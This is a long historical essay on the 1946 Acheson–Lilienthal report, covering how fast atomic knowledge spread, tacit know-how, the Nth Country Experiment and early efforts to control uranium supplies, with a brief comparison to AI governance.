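# The Acheson–Lilienthal argument: controlling weapons materials when knowledge cannot be kept secret

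## The 1946 report and its argument

The Acheson–Lilienthal report is the usual name for *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, a United States government document of March 1946. In it, Barnard, Oppenheimer and three colleagues (1946) proposed that nations hand over uranium mining and the plants that turn uranium into bomb material to a new world body, the Atomic Development Authority. They believed that no country could keep the knowledge of atomic weapons to itself for long, so they looked for a system of control that did not depend on secrecy. The Authority was never created, but the reasoning behind it is still relevant because any weapon whose science outsiders can learn raises the same question of whether something physical remains that governments can control.

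### Who wrote it and why

On 15 November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed what is now known as the Agreed Declaration. Truman read it aloud to reporters that morning (Truman Library, 1945). The three leaders called atomic weapons a means of destruction "hitherto unknown" and said that there could be no adequate military defence against them and that no single nation could have a monopoly of them. They asked for a United Nations commission to propose controls. They also conceded that no system of safeguards would by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons, which meant that controls could offer, at most, a good chance of warning.

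The Soviet Union agreed to the idea in Moscow that December, and the UN General Assembly set up the commission on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress). The US government now needed a position to present there. Secretary of State James Byrnes had already appointed a committee on 7 January, led by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Its other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had advised the White House on the bomb; General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built it; and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War.

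Acheson's committee passed the detailed work to a board of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power and development agency. Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas a vice-president of the chemical firm Monsanto, and Harry Winne a vice-president of General Electric. The board's leading physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by that laboratory, names him as the report's main author.

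The five worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks. They had expected to set out several options and recommend none, but they reached a unanimous recommendation. They dated their report 16 March, Acheson's committee sent it to Byrnes the next day, and the Department of State (1946) published it on 28 March. Byrnes presented it as a basis for public discussion, not as American policy.

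### Uranium, plutonium and reactors

Atomic energy comes from rearranging the nuclei of atoms, which releases vastly more energy than a fire does by rearranging their outer electrons. In fission, a neutron strikes a very heavy nucleus and splits it, releasing energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split further nuclei, the result is a chain reaction. This reaction can heat a power station if it is controlled, or cause an atomic explosion if it is uncontrolled and takes place in the right material.

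Fissile material ("fissionable" in the 1946 text) is material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two kinds used in bombs are uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 is an isotope, or form, of uranium that makes up less than one per cent of the natural metal. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain such a reaction. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. It is difficult because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, and in 1946 it required the enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, which keeps a controlled chain reaction going. The American reactors that made plutonium were at Hanford, in Washington State.

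A country that wants nuclear electricity needs the same mines and many of the same facilities as a country that wants a bomb. Thorium can also yield fissile material, but only with uranium to start the process.

### The five premises

Barnard and colleagues came to think it hopeless to outlaw the bomb, let each nation develop atomic energy for peaceful ends, and rely on inspectors to catch cheating. They had started with that idea, as had most people who thought about the problem in the autumn of 1945. Because peaceful and military work overlap for most of their course, inspectors would have to judge what a plant's operators intended. One estimate was that a single diffusion enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as meters and accounts. Wu points out that much of the case against inspection was political and organisational: the friction caused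 by crowds of privileged foreigners, the poor morale of people who only police others, and the suspicion between states that would each hold the makings of a bomb.

The board then asked how to limit inspection to a manageable task. Its argument has five premises, though the board did not number them.

1. Knowledge will spread. No nation can keep the science and technique of atomic weapons to itself for long.
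2. One scarce material is indispensable. Every route to an atomic weapon needs uranium.
3. Turning that material into weapons takes large, conspicuous plants.
4. If nations may not do this work at all, any instance of it is a clear warning.
5. Only an international owner that does the work itself can keep the system sound.

The board took Premise 1 from the Agreed Declaration, and the consultants admitted that it was perhaps the declaration's most controversial point. Some Americans held that the Manhattan Project had drawn on so much experience and industry that nobody else could repeat it unaided. Barnard and colleagues replied that competent scientists everywhere already knew the principal findings, that a bomb requires the same industry nations build to raise their standard of living, and that the incentive to try was overwhelming. They distinguished theory, which one person can give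 another in a conversation or a formula, from know-how, the practical skill that people get only by doing the work, and said that disclosing the first would not hand over the second. Even so, they expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years.

This alone would suggest that control was hopeless, but premise 2 provides a basis for it. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Summerscales quotes, traces the plan to Oppenheimer's belief that control had to rest on something other than secrecy, since without raw uranium "no amount of knowledge" could produce a bomb. The board argued that protection would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. But only the heaviest nuclei split readily, and uranium is the only natural substance that can keep a chain reaction going. The consultants also considered the joining of light nuclei, which powers the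 sun, and judged that nobody would sustain it on earth in the foreseeable future.

The board was much surer that uranium was indispensable than that it was scarce. It accepted that uranium and thorium are fairly abundant across the world and that prospectors would find new sources. It considered only high-concentration ores rare, and for this it relied on what was "apparently" the view of the geologists. It asked only that a system based on these two elements stay valid for "the next decade or two". Critics nevertheless attacked the claim that uranium was indispensable. In April the Department of State released a statement in which twelve Manhattan Project scientists repeated that there was no foreseeable method of releasing atomic energy without uranium. Two of the twelve, Oppenheimer and Thomas, had sat on the board, so the statement was not entirely independent, but the others included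 Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physics at Los Alamos, and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium.

Premise 3 drew on what the consultants had seen at Oak Ridge, where the plants were huge and used enormous amounts of power. Barnard and colleagues are less consistent here than elsewhere about whether a nation could hide such plants. At one point they allow that a country might conceal even a vast effort. Some twenty-five pages later they hold that a secret programme running from mine to bomb, on a scale large enough to be a threat, should be "impossible to hide". The two passages can be reconciled if the later one assumes the plan is in force, since a cheat would then have to conceal every step at once while the Authority's geologists and engineers were already working in the country. On that reading, a bomb programme would be visible partly because of its machinery and partly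 because of the rules around it. The board also knew that the machinery might change, and wrote that the bulk of the Oak Ridge plants was "not a law of nature".

Premise 4 moves the argument from physics to law and is probably its most original step. A treaty can forbid an activity only when it is done for weapons (a purpose-based ban), or forbid it for any purpose (an activity-based ban). Under a purpose-based ban, an inspector who finds a uranium mine must still learn where the ore is going, whereas under an activity-based ban, a mine opened by anyone but the international agency is in itself a "red light". Because mining is the first step toward a bomb, detecting it also gives other nations a long warning time, the interval between detecting a violation and the violator having a usable weapon. The board said little about what they should do with that time. It spoke of "appropriate action",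 alone or in concert, and left punishment to others, among them Bernard Baruch, who took a revised plan to the United Nations that June.

If a ban stops every nation from mining uranium or making plutonium, either the world does without atomic energy or somebody else has to do the work. The consultants wanted to keep atomic energy because they hoped for electric power and advances in medicine and research, and they thought any attempt to suppress inquiry would fail. They could not keep only the safe activities, because these depended on dangerous ones. In its chapter on "safe" and "dangerous" activities, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that any reactor safe enough for a nation to run would need fuel from a dangerous plant, and that for every kilowatt generated in safe reactors, about one more would come from dangerous ones. An international body therefore had to run the dangerous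 plants.

Premise 5 goes further by requiring whoever polices the work to do it as well. Barnard and colleagues argued that inspectors cannot search intelligently for a factory if they have never heard of its operating principle, and that an agency that only inspects will fall behind the people it inspects. They thought a growing industry would attract good engineers, whereas policing would attract the sort of men who had joined the Prohibition squads. They also thought that much of the fear that drives cheating would disappear once nations stopped competing for ore and plants.

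These arguments are not equally strong. The one about expertise is hard to fault, but it supports an inspectorate with first-rate laboratories, which is much less than ownership of every uranium mine in the world. The case for ownership depends mainly on the argument about rivalry, and so on a political judgement, which nuclear physics could not settle, that governments would trust a common enterprise more than they feared each other.

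### The Atomic Development Authority

The Authority would work under the United Nations with staff from many countries. Barnard and colleagues wanted it to own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, mine and refine the ore, enrich uranium, run the reactors that make plutonium, and be the only body doing research on atomic explosives. Nations, universities and companies could do the rest, some of it under licence: medical and scientific work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors, and in time power reactors running on fuel that the Authority had denatured (mixed with other isotopes to make it harder to use in bombs). The Authority would keep redrawing the line between safe and dangerous work as the technology changed. It would need little formal inspection except of raw materials, and might ask an international court for access to a suspicious site that it had no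 right to enter. It would have at most a token guard and would protect its plants and stockpiles by spreading them among nations, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would face rivals with plants and stockpiles of their own. The United States would give up its mines, plants and bombs by stages, on a timetable that the board left to negotiation.

### Material things

On its last page, the board reassures American readers who were worried about a long transition. Even if the effort collapsed halfway, it argues, the United States would still be in a favourable position, one that would "depend upon material things" and less and less upon "keeping nations and individuals ignorant". This reassurance about American advantage also summarizes the report's general idea. A country whose safety depends on the ignorance of others becomes less safe as knowledge spreads. Control over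 material things can outlast the spread of knowledge, provided that the right things exist and someone can control them.

The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If no material is indispensable, a control body has nothing to own. If small, ordinary workshops are enough, a banned activity can go on undetected, without any warning. If thousands of hospitals, farms and factories need the dangerous activity for legitimate reasons, neither an outright ban nor a single world owner seems practical.

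People who return to 1946 today often compare the bomb with artificial intelligence. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian whom Summerscales interviewed, asks whether the world is now in "September 1945, for AI". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find the episode instructive but warn that private firms lead the development of AI, that the barriers to entry are lower, and that the nuclear supply chain appears easier to control. The five premises also allow a comparison in which AI is treated as a source of knowledge rather than as a weapon. AI systems can now give a great many people expert advice on biology and chemistry, which bears on premise 1 but leaves open whether those fields contain anything that could serve as the point of control, as uranium did in the board's plan. The premises therefore need to be tested against both the record of nuclear weapons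 since 1946 and the case of chemical and biological weapons, whose ingredients may turn out to be closer to the board's clay and iron than to uranium.

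## Could atomic secrets be kept?

Premise 1 says that secrecy can delay other countries but cannot keep a government safe indefinitely, because the delay will run out. Barnard and colleagues' forecast of five to twenty years allowed for such a delay, and they wanted the United States to keep the most dangerous part of its knowledge secret for some of that time. Whether the premise is right depends on how long the delay was, which we can estimate roughly from the history of the first nuclear programmes.

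### Disclosure by stages

The board divided the American monopoly into physical facilities and knowledge, and divided the knowledge into theory and know-how. Theory would help a rival rule out approaches that do not work, settle some features of the design early, and begin several steps at once instead of one after another. The board would not put a firm figure on the time saved, because it did not know how far the rival had already got. The saving might be nothing or "a year or so". Even with all the theory, a country would need a major programme "surely lasting many years".

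Acheson's committee estimated in its covering letter that the information needed for the first United Nations talks might save as much as a year for a nation with the industry, scientists and raw materials to arm itself with atomic weapons in five years. The information would make no appreciable difference to a slower programme. The committee seriously doubted that any nation, leaving aside Britain and Canada, could keep to a five-year schedule.

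The Acheson–Lilienthal Report outlined at least four stages of disclosure. Delegates and national legislatures would first learn enough to judge whether the plan could work, which would include almost no know-how. Once governments had founded the proposed international Authority, it would receive most of the remaining science. It would receive industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and would learn how to build a bomb last, when it took over research on atomic explosives.

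To check that the first stage was safe, the board turned to a December 1945 report on what the government could publish, written by seven scientists, among them Oppenheimer and the other wartime heads of the Manhattan Project's main laboratories. The seven sorted the project's secrets into three classes. They recommended releasing the first at once and the second eventually (the board supposed this was because continued secrecy would hold back American science). They advised against releasing the third, which covered the manufacture of weapons and the running of production plants, until effective international control existed. The board found that everything the UN delegates would need was already public or fell into the first two classes.

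In the short run, the board and the defenders of secrecy wanted to protect much the same things, but they disagreed about where the process should end. Once the plan was fully working, the board wrote, "there will no longer be secrets about atomic energy", because it did not believe nations could jointly control something only some of them understood.

### The Smyth Report and the Atomic Energy Act

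Before the atomic bomb was built, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their research on fission secret. The researcher Katja Grace judges that his success was limited or ambiguous at best (reported in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves released the Smyth Report, the American government's official account of the Manhattan Project, written by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Smyth's stated reason, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011), was that the people of a free country must know the facts if they are to decide the questions raised by the bomb wisely. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, adds a more practical motive, to head off lurid speculation. The release alarmed the more cautious British government. The report, which foreigners could read as easily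 as Americans, described the physics of fission and, in general terms, the processes for making fissile material, but it did not discuss the more difficult of the two wartime bomb designs.

*Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013) traces how Congress changed its atomic energy bill during the months when the board's report appeared. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill read as if the atomic scientists had written it, with civilian control and much less secrecy than the army wanted. In February 1946 Groves leaked to the press the story of Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet defector who had exposed a spy ring in Canada. The ring did not much worry Groves, who had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered really important, but the leak badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. In April, within weeks of the report's publication, the Senate committee added "restricted data" to the bill as a legal category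 for information about making atomic weapons and fissile material. The House then required the FBI to investigate every employee with access to such data, and raised the penalty for espionage to death or life imprisonment.

Truman signed the result, the Atomic Energy Act, in August. Half of it kept the open spirit of McMahon's first draft, but the other half, Wellerstein points out, directly contradicted it. Lawyers came to describe restricted data as "born classified", meaning it is secret as soon as someone thinks of it, without an official having to classify it. The Act also ended atomic collaboration with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

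Groves had another reason to think the monopoly would last. In a 1948 magazine article quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the "precision industry, technical skill or scientific numerical strength" to come close to repeating the Manhattan Project. This argument rested more on industrial capacity than on secrecy. If Groves was right, the United States could have published a good deal and still kept its lead. The board had heard this kind of argument in 1946 and rejected it, although the covering letter that Groves signed expressed doubts about a five-year programme that partly supported his view.

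### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, less than three and a half years after the board dated its report. The test shocked Groves and, according to Physics Today, came much earlier than the United States had expected. *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account on the website of the aviation company MiGFlug, gives the CIA's "most probable date" as mid-1953.

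Secrecy had failed well before Congress legislated for it in the Act of 1946. Soviet intelligence knew of the Western research by September 1941, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans would test in July and drop on Nagasaki in August. Four months after Truman signed the Act, the army codebreaker Meredith Gardner decrypted a wartime Soviet cable that listed scientists at Los Alamos. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth Soviet spy at the laboratory, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

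For some time the Soviet leaders did little with the intelligence they had. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), in an account of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, reports that Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the project, could not tell his colleagues about the espionage. Instead, he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and they did the research themselves. Lavrenti Beria, the chief of the secret police, doubted the intelligence, and nobody at the top felt any urgency until Hiroshima. Stalin then ordered a crash programme, and The New York Review of Books recounts that Kurchatov set out to follow the same route as the Manhattan Project.

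Yuli Khariton, who led the work on the Soviet bomb, received Fuchs's material in the second half of 1945. His team was already working on its own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer. Khariton had to justify his request for 70 people for the new laboratory, and he eventually needed many times that number. MacKenzie quotes his later judgement that Soviet scientists and engineers "had to do all the same calculations and experiments" regardless of Fuchs. Engineering gave them the most trouble, and the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original.

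Khariton had an obvious reason to play down what his country owed to a spy, but the size of his staff and the length of the work partly support his account. The data Fuchs stole and the Smyth Report together saved the Soviet team effort by giving it the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. This was the first benefit that Barnard and colleagues expected a rival to gain from theory.

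Estimates of the time saved by spying are rough. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 1994 that the spies may have saved Soviet scientists about two years, "according to some estimates", and MiGFlug puts the historians' range at one to two. The effect is even harder to estimate because Soviet and Eastern European mines yielded enough uranium ore for industrial-scale work only by 1948. If the uranium supply set the date of the first Soviet test, then knowing the design early helped Stalin rather little, and tighter security at Los Alamos would not have delayed the test much.

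Even so, these figures fit the 1946 forecasts much better than they fit Groves's. Adding one or two years to August 1949 puts an unaided Soviet test between the summers of 1950 and 1951, at the low end of the board's range of five to twenty years. The covering letter's estimate also holds up. Acheson's committee thought that disclosing some theory might save a rival up to a year. Fuchs gave away far more, including the information the committee meant to hold back until the last stage, and his disclosures seem to have saved the Soviets a year or two.

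### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s much more was public, and American officials were asking how many countries might follow the first four. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by the 1970s. In spring 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began a secret test of how far published knowledge would take a small country. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) quotes the aim as "to see if a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" and restricted to unclassified technology, could produce a credible weapon design. A few such weapons were supposed to be enough to change a small nation's foreign relations.

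The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified government records, has compiled most of what is known about the project. Livermore chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use open literature and have unclassified computing done for them, but they had to avoid secret material. They still needed security clearances, because under the Atomic Energy Act anything they worked out about weapons would itself be secret. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that no expert could reveal anything by looking surprised.

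The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took almost three years and about three person-years of effort, ending in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test". Dobson and Selden learned the result only after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

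How far the result generalises is open to argument. The three years the physicists took may exaggerate the difficulty, since they chose the harder of the two wartime designs, partly because they found it more appealing, and admitted that they could have finished the other much sooner. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that the government of a real Nth country might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem. But Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore selected its staff strictly, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which nobody at Los Alamos had known for certain.

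The larger limitation is that the experiment produced only a paper design. The three physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had laboratories, workshops and explosives plants, and they did not have to produce any fissile material. An appendix to their report estimated that making the plutonium would be the main expense of the whole enterprise, typically about $60 million to build the plants and then some $10 million a year to run them, with a staff of several hundred.

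The experiment comes close to settling the matter as far as theory is concerned. Twenty years after the Act, three beginners could reconstruct a workable design from sources anyone could consult. The American government still protects such designs. When the Department of Energy's reviewers released the reports, they removed almost all the technical content, including the list of published works that the physicists had read. The Archive finds that judgement hard to fault. A reader who knew which sources had proved useful could skip much of the three years' work.

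### Know-how as a barrier

Frank told the officials he briefed that many people after the war had believed in "some secret to the atomic bomb" that someone could pass to another country on a few pieces of paper. He thought most technical people knew this was wrong, because understanding is much harder to transfer than a blueprint. The board had made the same distinction between theory and know-how.

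Scholars now call such know-how tacit knowledge. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain, who remarked that "we can know more than we can tell". People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols and send it anywhere. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, following the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into that form, and that perhaps nobody can. Riding a bicycle is the usual example.

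In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, their skill would die with them, and nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented. The textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb about two generations later would have to reinvent a good part of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw no reason to expect this to be easier than the first invention.

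Their first evidence is the history of Los Alamos. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Early plans for the laboratory called for a few dozen scientists and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, because turning known physics into a working bomb raised many practical problems. They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that computer programs could not replace judgement, and that only a few dozen people in the country were fully experienced.

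Their third kind of evidence is the spread of the bomb from country to country. If written knowledge were enough, each new programme should have been quicker than the last. The dates MacKenzie gives for the first five programmes do not show this.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | What the bomb designers had to start from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Known nuclear physics |
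| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Fuchs's description and the Smyth Report |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Former Los Alamos staff and a manual they wrote from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Published science, with no veterans of American bomb design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | General Soviet training, and some papers that Soviet advisers left behind |

Britain is the most telling case. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, in most of the laboratory's divisions, and they hoped to copy the American bomb without repeating "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They knew what the finished bomb should be like but often not how to make its parts. They had left their written records in America, so they had to repeat experiments to recover the numbers. The bomb they built was noticeably different from the American one.

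Such comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because the countries differed in much besides what they knew. Britain had less to spend on making fissile material, and its bomb project had to compete with other departments for skilled staff. War had devastated the Soviet Union, and French politicians were divided over whether to have a bomb at all. MacKenzie also concedes that the first tests of all the later nuclear states seem to have worked. If bomb-making depended heavily on a local craft, one would expect some of them to have failed.

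The failures came instead at Livermore, which opened in 1952 with access to everything that Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests fizzled, the first so badly that the tower under the device stayed standing. The episode is often cited in this literature, but Livermore's designers had deliberately set out to do something new. Their failures suggest that novel designs are hard without experience, but are much weaker evidence that an old design is hard to repeat. The interviews also need caution because, as MacKenzie acknowledges, some of the designers who praised judgement were also fighting a ban on the tests by which they acquired it.

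MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their argument in three ways. Countries that start later know roughly how hard building a bomb is, which the Americans did not. They can also draw on relevant skills from civilian nuclear power and ordinary military engineering. Finally, nobody can rule out a simpler route to a crude but workable bomb.

Dennis's 2013 article *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, accepts most of their history but draws a more modest conclusion. The lack of tacit knowledge, he writes, is not a "show stopper" but a "show slower". A programme without it fails more often at the start, costs more and takes longer, and other governments can use the extra time. He cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. The gift appears to have had little effect on how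 fast Pakistan got a bomb of its own. For the same reason, he doubts that Libya could have used the weapons complex that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan promised to sell it.

Dennis also argues, however, that skill does not stay tacit for ever, because it can be built into equipment. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once depended on the rare technician with "golden hands", but a laboratory can now buy a machine and train people to use it. A country that buys such equipment therefore acquires some of the know-how. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that Iraq, which was more successful than most at buying such equipment before 1991, still needed time to learn to run it and had not solved all its problems when war ended the programme. That is a fair answer for Iraq in 1991, but it does not show that later buyers with better machines would have as much difficulty.

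Disarmament scholars still discuss the idea of uninvention, though less prominently. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a system of materials, skills and institutions. This emphasis seems about right, since there is no evidence in the record that forgetting alone would permanently keep a determined state from the bomb.

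### What secrecy bought

The delay had two sources. One was secrecy itself, meaning classification, clearances and the threat of prison. Spies are thought to have saved the Soviet Union perhaps one or two years, which is roughly how long secrecy would have delayed it had they been stopped. Secrecy could have delayed a small country in the 1960s by at most the three years that Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden needed, and probably by less, since a real government could have picked the easier design. The Act's most visible effect was on Britain, which had to work out again what its own scientists had helped to discover.

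The other source of delay was the need to acquire know-how, which probably slowed each new programme more than classification did. No law created that barrier, and Fuchs could not pass the know-how on in documents from Los Alamos. A state could acquire it with a few thousand people and several years of work, and every state in the table did so.

On this evidence, premise 1 holds for states, and the shorter estimates in the board's range were more accurate than the longer ones. The delays were real, and a government could have achieved something in four years of negotiation. But the delays do not simply add up, because a country with no fissile material can have its physicists work on the design while it builds reactors or enrichment plants. Keeping the design secret delays such a country only if the design is finished after the material is ready.

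## Which nuclear materials could be controlled

A bomb design is useless to a country without the material to build it, so the 1946 plan depends heavily on premise 2, which combines two claims. Barnard and colleagues held that every route to an atomic weapon starts with uranium, and that is still true. They also assumed that one owner could control the world's uranium at the mine, but within five years American geologists were finding it in too many kinds of rock for that to work. Governments kept the idea of controlling a material, but they moved the control from the ore to the enriched uranium and plutonium made from it.

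### Why it had to be uranium

Only very light and very heavy nuclei release energy on a large scale. Most ordinary rock is made of elements in between, so *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* could rule out clay and iron as sources of atomic energy. If a country could get atomic energy from clay, any clay pit might supply a bomb programme, and a control agency would have no reason to watch some sites more closely than others.

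Physicists in 1946 knew of perhaps a dozen kinds of nucleus that would undergo fission, and the board expected them to find more. But only the most highly charged nuclei split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction, and of these only uranium occurs in nature in any quantity. Because this limit comes from the structure of the nucleus rather than the state of engineering, the board did not expect any later discovery to change it.

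Thorium, which is slightly more abundant than uranium, yields fissile material (uranium-233) only if uranium is used to start the process, so absolute control of uranium would have been enough. The board added thorium because it did not expect control to be absolute, and any uranium that escaped control would be more dangerous in a country with plenty of thorium. The two elements also occur together in some deposits, which made it convenient to control both.

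The claim about uranium has held up for eighty years. According to *Uranium 2024* (2025), a survey by the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency, no fission power "of any kind" is possible without uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, also monitors neptunium and americium, two other elements that might serve in a nuclear explosive. Both form when reactor fuel is irradiated, so a country without uranium would have neither. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, estimates the size of arsenals that governments keep secret based partly on how much fissile material each country has probably produced.

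### Fusion and the hydrogen bomb

Fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, was the only exception the board took seriously, because hydrogen is at least as easy to find as clay. Barnard and colleagues explained that the reactions themselves keep the sun's core hot, while the sun's enormous gravity holds it together. Nobody knew how to reproduce these conditions on earth, and they added that "we may very well never learn to do so".

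On 1 November 1952 the United States set off a fusion explosion in the Pacific hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. The board had written only that people would not be able to maintain fusion reactions, which did not rule out an explosion. The wording may have been deliberate, since Oppenheimer knew that Los Alamos had studied a fusion weapon during the war. But an ordinary reader in 1946 would have wrongly concluded that fusion was no cause for worry.

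Premise 2 still holds for hydrogen bombs, because they need a fission explosion to set off their fusion fuel. A country with no uranium therefore cannot build one. Friess, Kütt and colleagues estimate world stocks of fissile material for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. They state that fissile material is essential to every type of nuclear explosive, including the most advanced thermonuclear weapons.

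The hydrogen bomb weakened the link between the amount of fissile material a country has and the destruction it can cause. In 1946, an agency that limited a country's fissile material would also have roughly limited the damage it could do. Since 1952, the same limit has restricted the number of weapons much more than their power. This matters when deciding how much missing material to tolerate.

Only a weapon that started fusion without any fission would completely disprove the premise, and none is publicly known. In 2022 lasers at Livermore produced a fusion reaction that released more energy than the laser light had delivered, but the lasers fill a building the size of a sports stadium. To prepare for surprises of this kind, the board planned for its Authority to do its own research on explosives, so that it would be the first to know if another material became dangerous and could extend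 the controls to cover it.

### The Combined Development Trust

Before the board met, General Groves had already tried something similar to its plan for international control, but secretly and for only two governments. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium and thorium. The trust decided where to look using intelligence from the Murray Hill Area Project, whose staff read tens of thousands of documents, most of them in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. To hide the cost from Congress, the Manhattan Project paid tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

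The most prized source of uranium was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, where the ore was typically 65 per cent uranium. Summerscales notes that the mine was so important that it disappeared from maps. Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to its output in 1945, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union.

On 3 December 1945 Groves (1945) told Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 per cent of uranium output from the countries then producing it. Later writers have tended to inflate this figure. The historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes it as 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, but Groves was counting only the output of working mines. His figures for ore still in the ground were much less favourable. Of the large, lower-grade deposits that companies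 could soon develop, the British Empire held 60 per cent, in South Africa, and Sweden held the rest. Of the poorer deposits that somebody might develop in ten years or more, regardless of cost, the Trust's nations had only 35 per cent, and the rest were in Russia and Argentina.

Groves called the Russian ore "far inferior" and thought it would very likely stay in the ground "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He also told Patterson that complete control over the world's uranium and thorium was impossible.

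He sat on Acheson's committee a few weeks later, while the board was writing that rich ores occurred "only under very special geologic conditions". His letter does not quite contradict this, since he conceded only that poor ores were widespread. The board's plan also did not depend on the Trust's methods. The Trust had to bargain with governments that could refuse, whereas a treaty would have made every mine outside the Authority illegal. But the letter shows that a member of the committee already knew how little control of rich ore would hinder a government willing to mine poor ore at any price.

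### Stalin's uranium

The Soviet Union mined low-grade uranium ore for its bomb programme. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the Soviet bomb back to a little-known radium mine in Central Asia, discovered at the end of the nineteenth century, but for years the region yielded very little uranium. *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days* (Ichikawa, 2021) gives figures from published Soviet records. In 1946 the main Central Asian enterprise mined 18,000 tonnes of ore. The ore was about 0.07 per cent uranium, and Soviet plants recovered little more than half of that uranium, so the year's ore yielded seven tonnes of metal. The first experimental reactor and the first plutonium reactor together needed about 150 tonnes.

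Foreign uranium filled much of the gap. Of the 100.8 tonnes the Soviet Union obtained in 1946, 62 came from abroad. Soviet physicists searching occupied Germany had also found about 100 tonnes of crude uranium oxide, which the Germans had made from Congolese ore after overrunning Belgium. Some of the first Soviet uranium therefore came from the Congo, whose output the Trust had worked hard to buy.

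The Red Army occupied the Jáchymov mines in Czechoslovakia in August 1945, as soon as Stalin had decided to match the American bomb. The Historical Association points out that nobody yet knew about the richest uranium in Europe, which lay just across the border in Saxony, inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Ore from these two areas was two or three times as rich as Soviet ore. Up to 1950, Soviet imports from Eastern Europe were sometimes three or four times domestic production.

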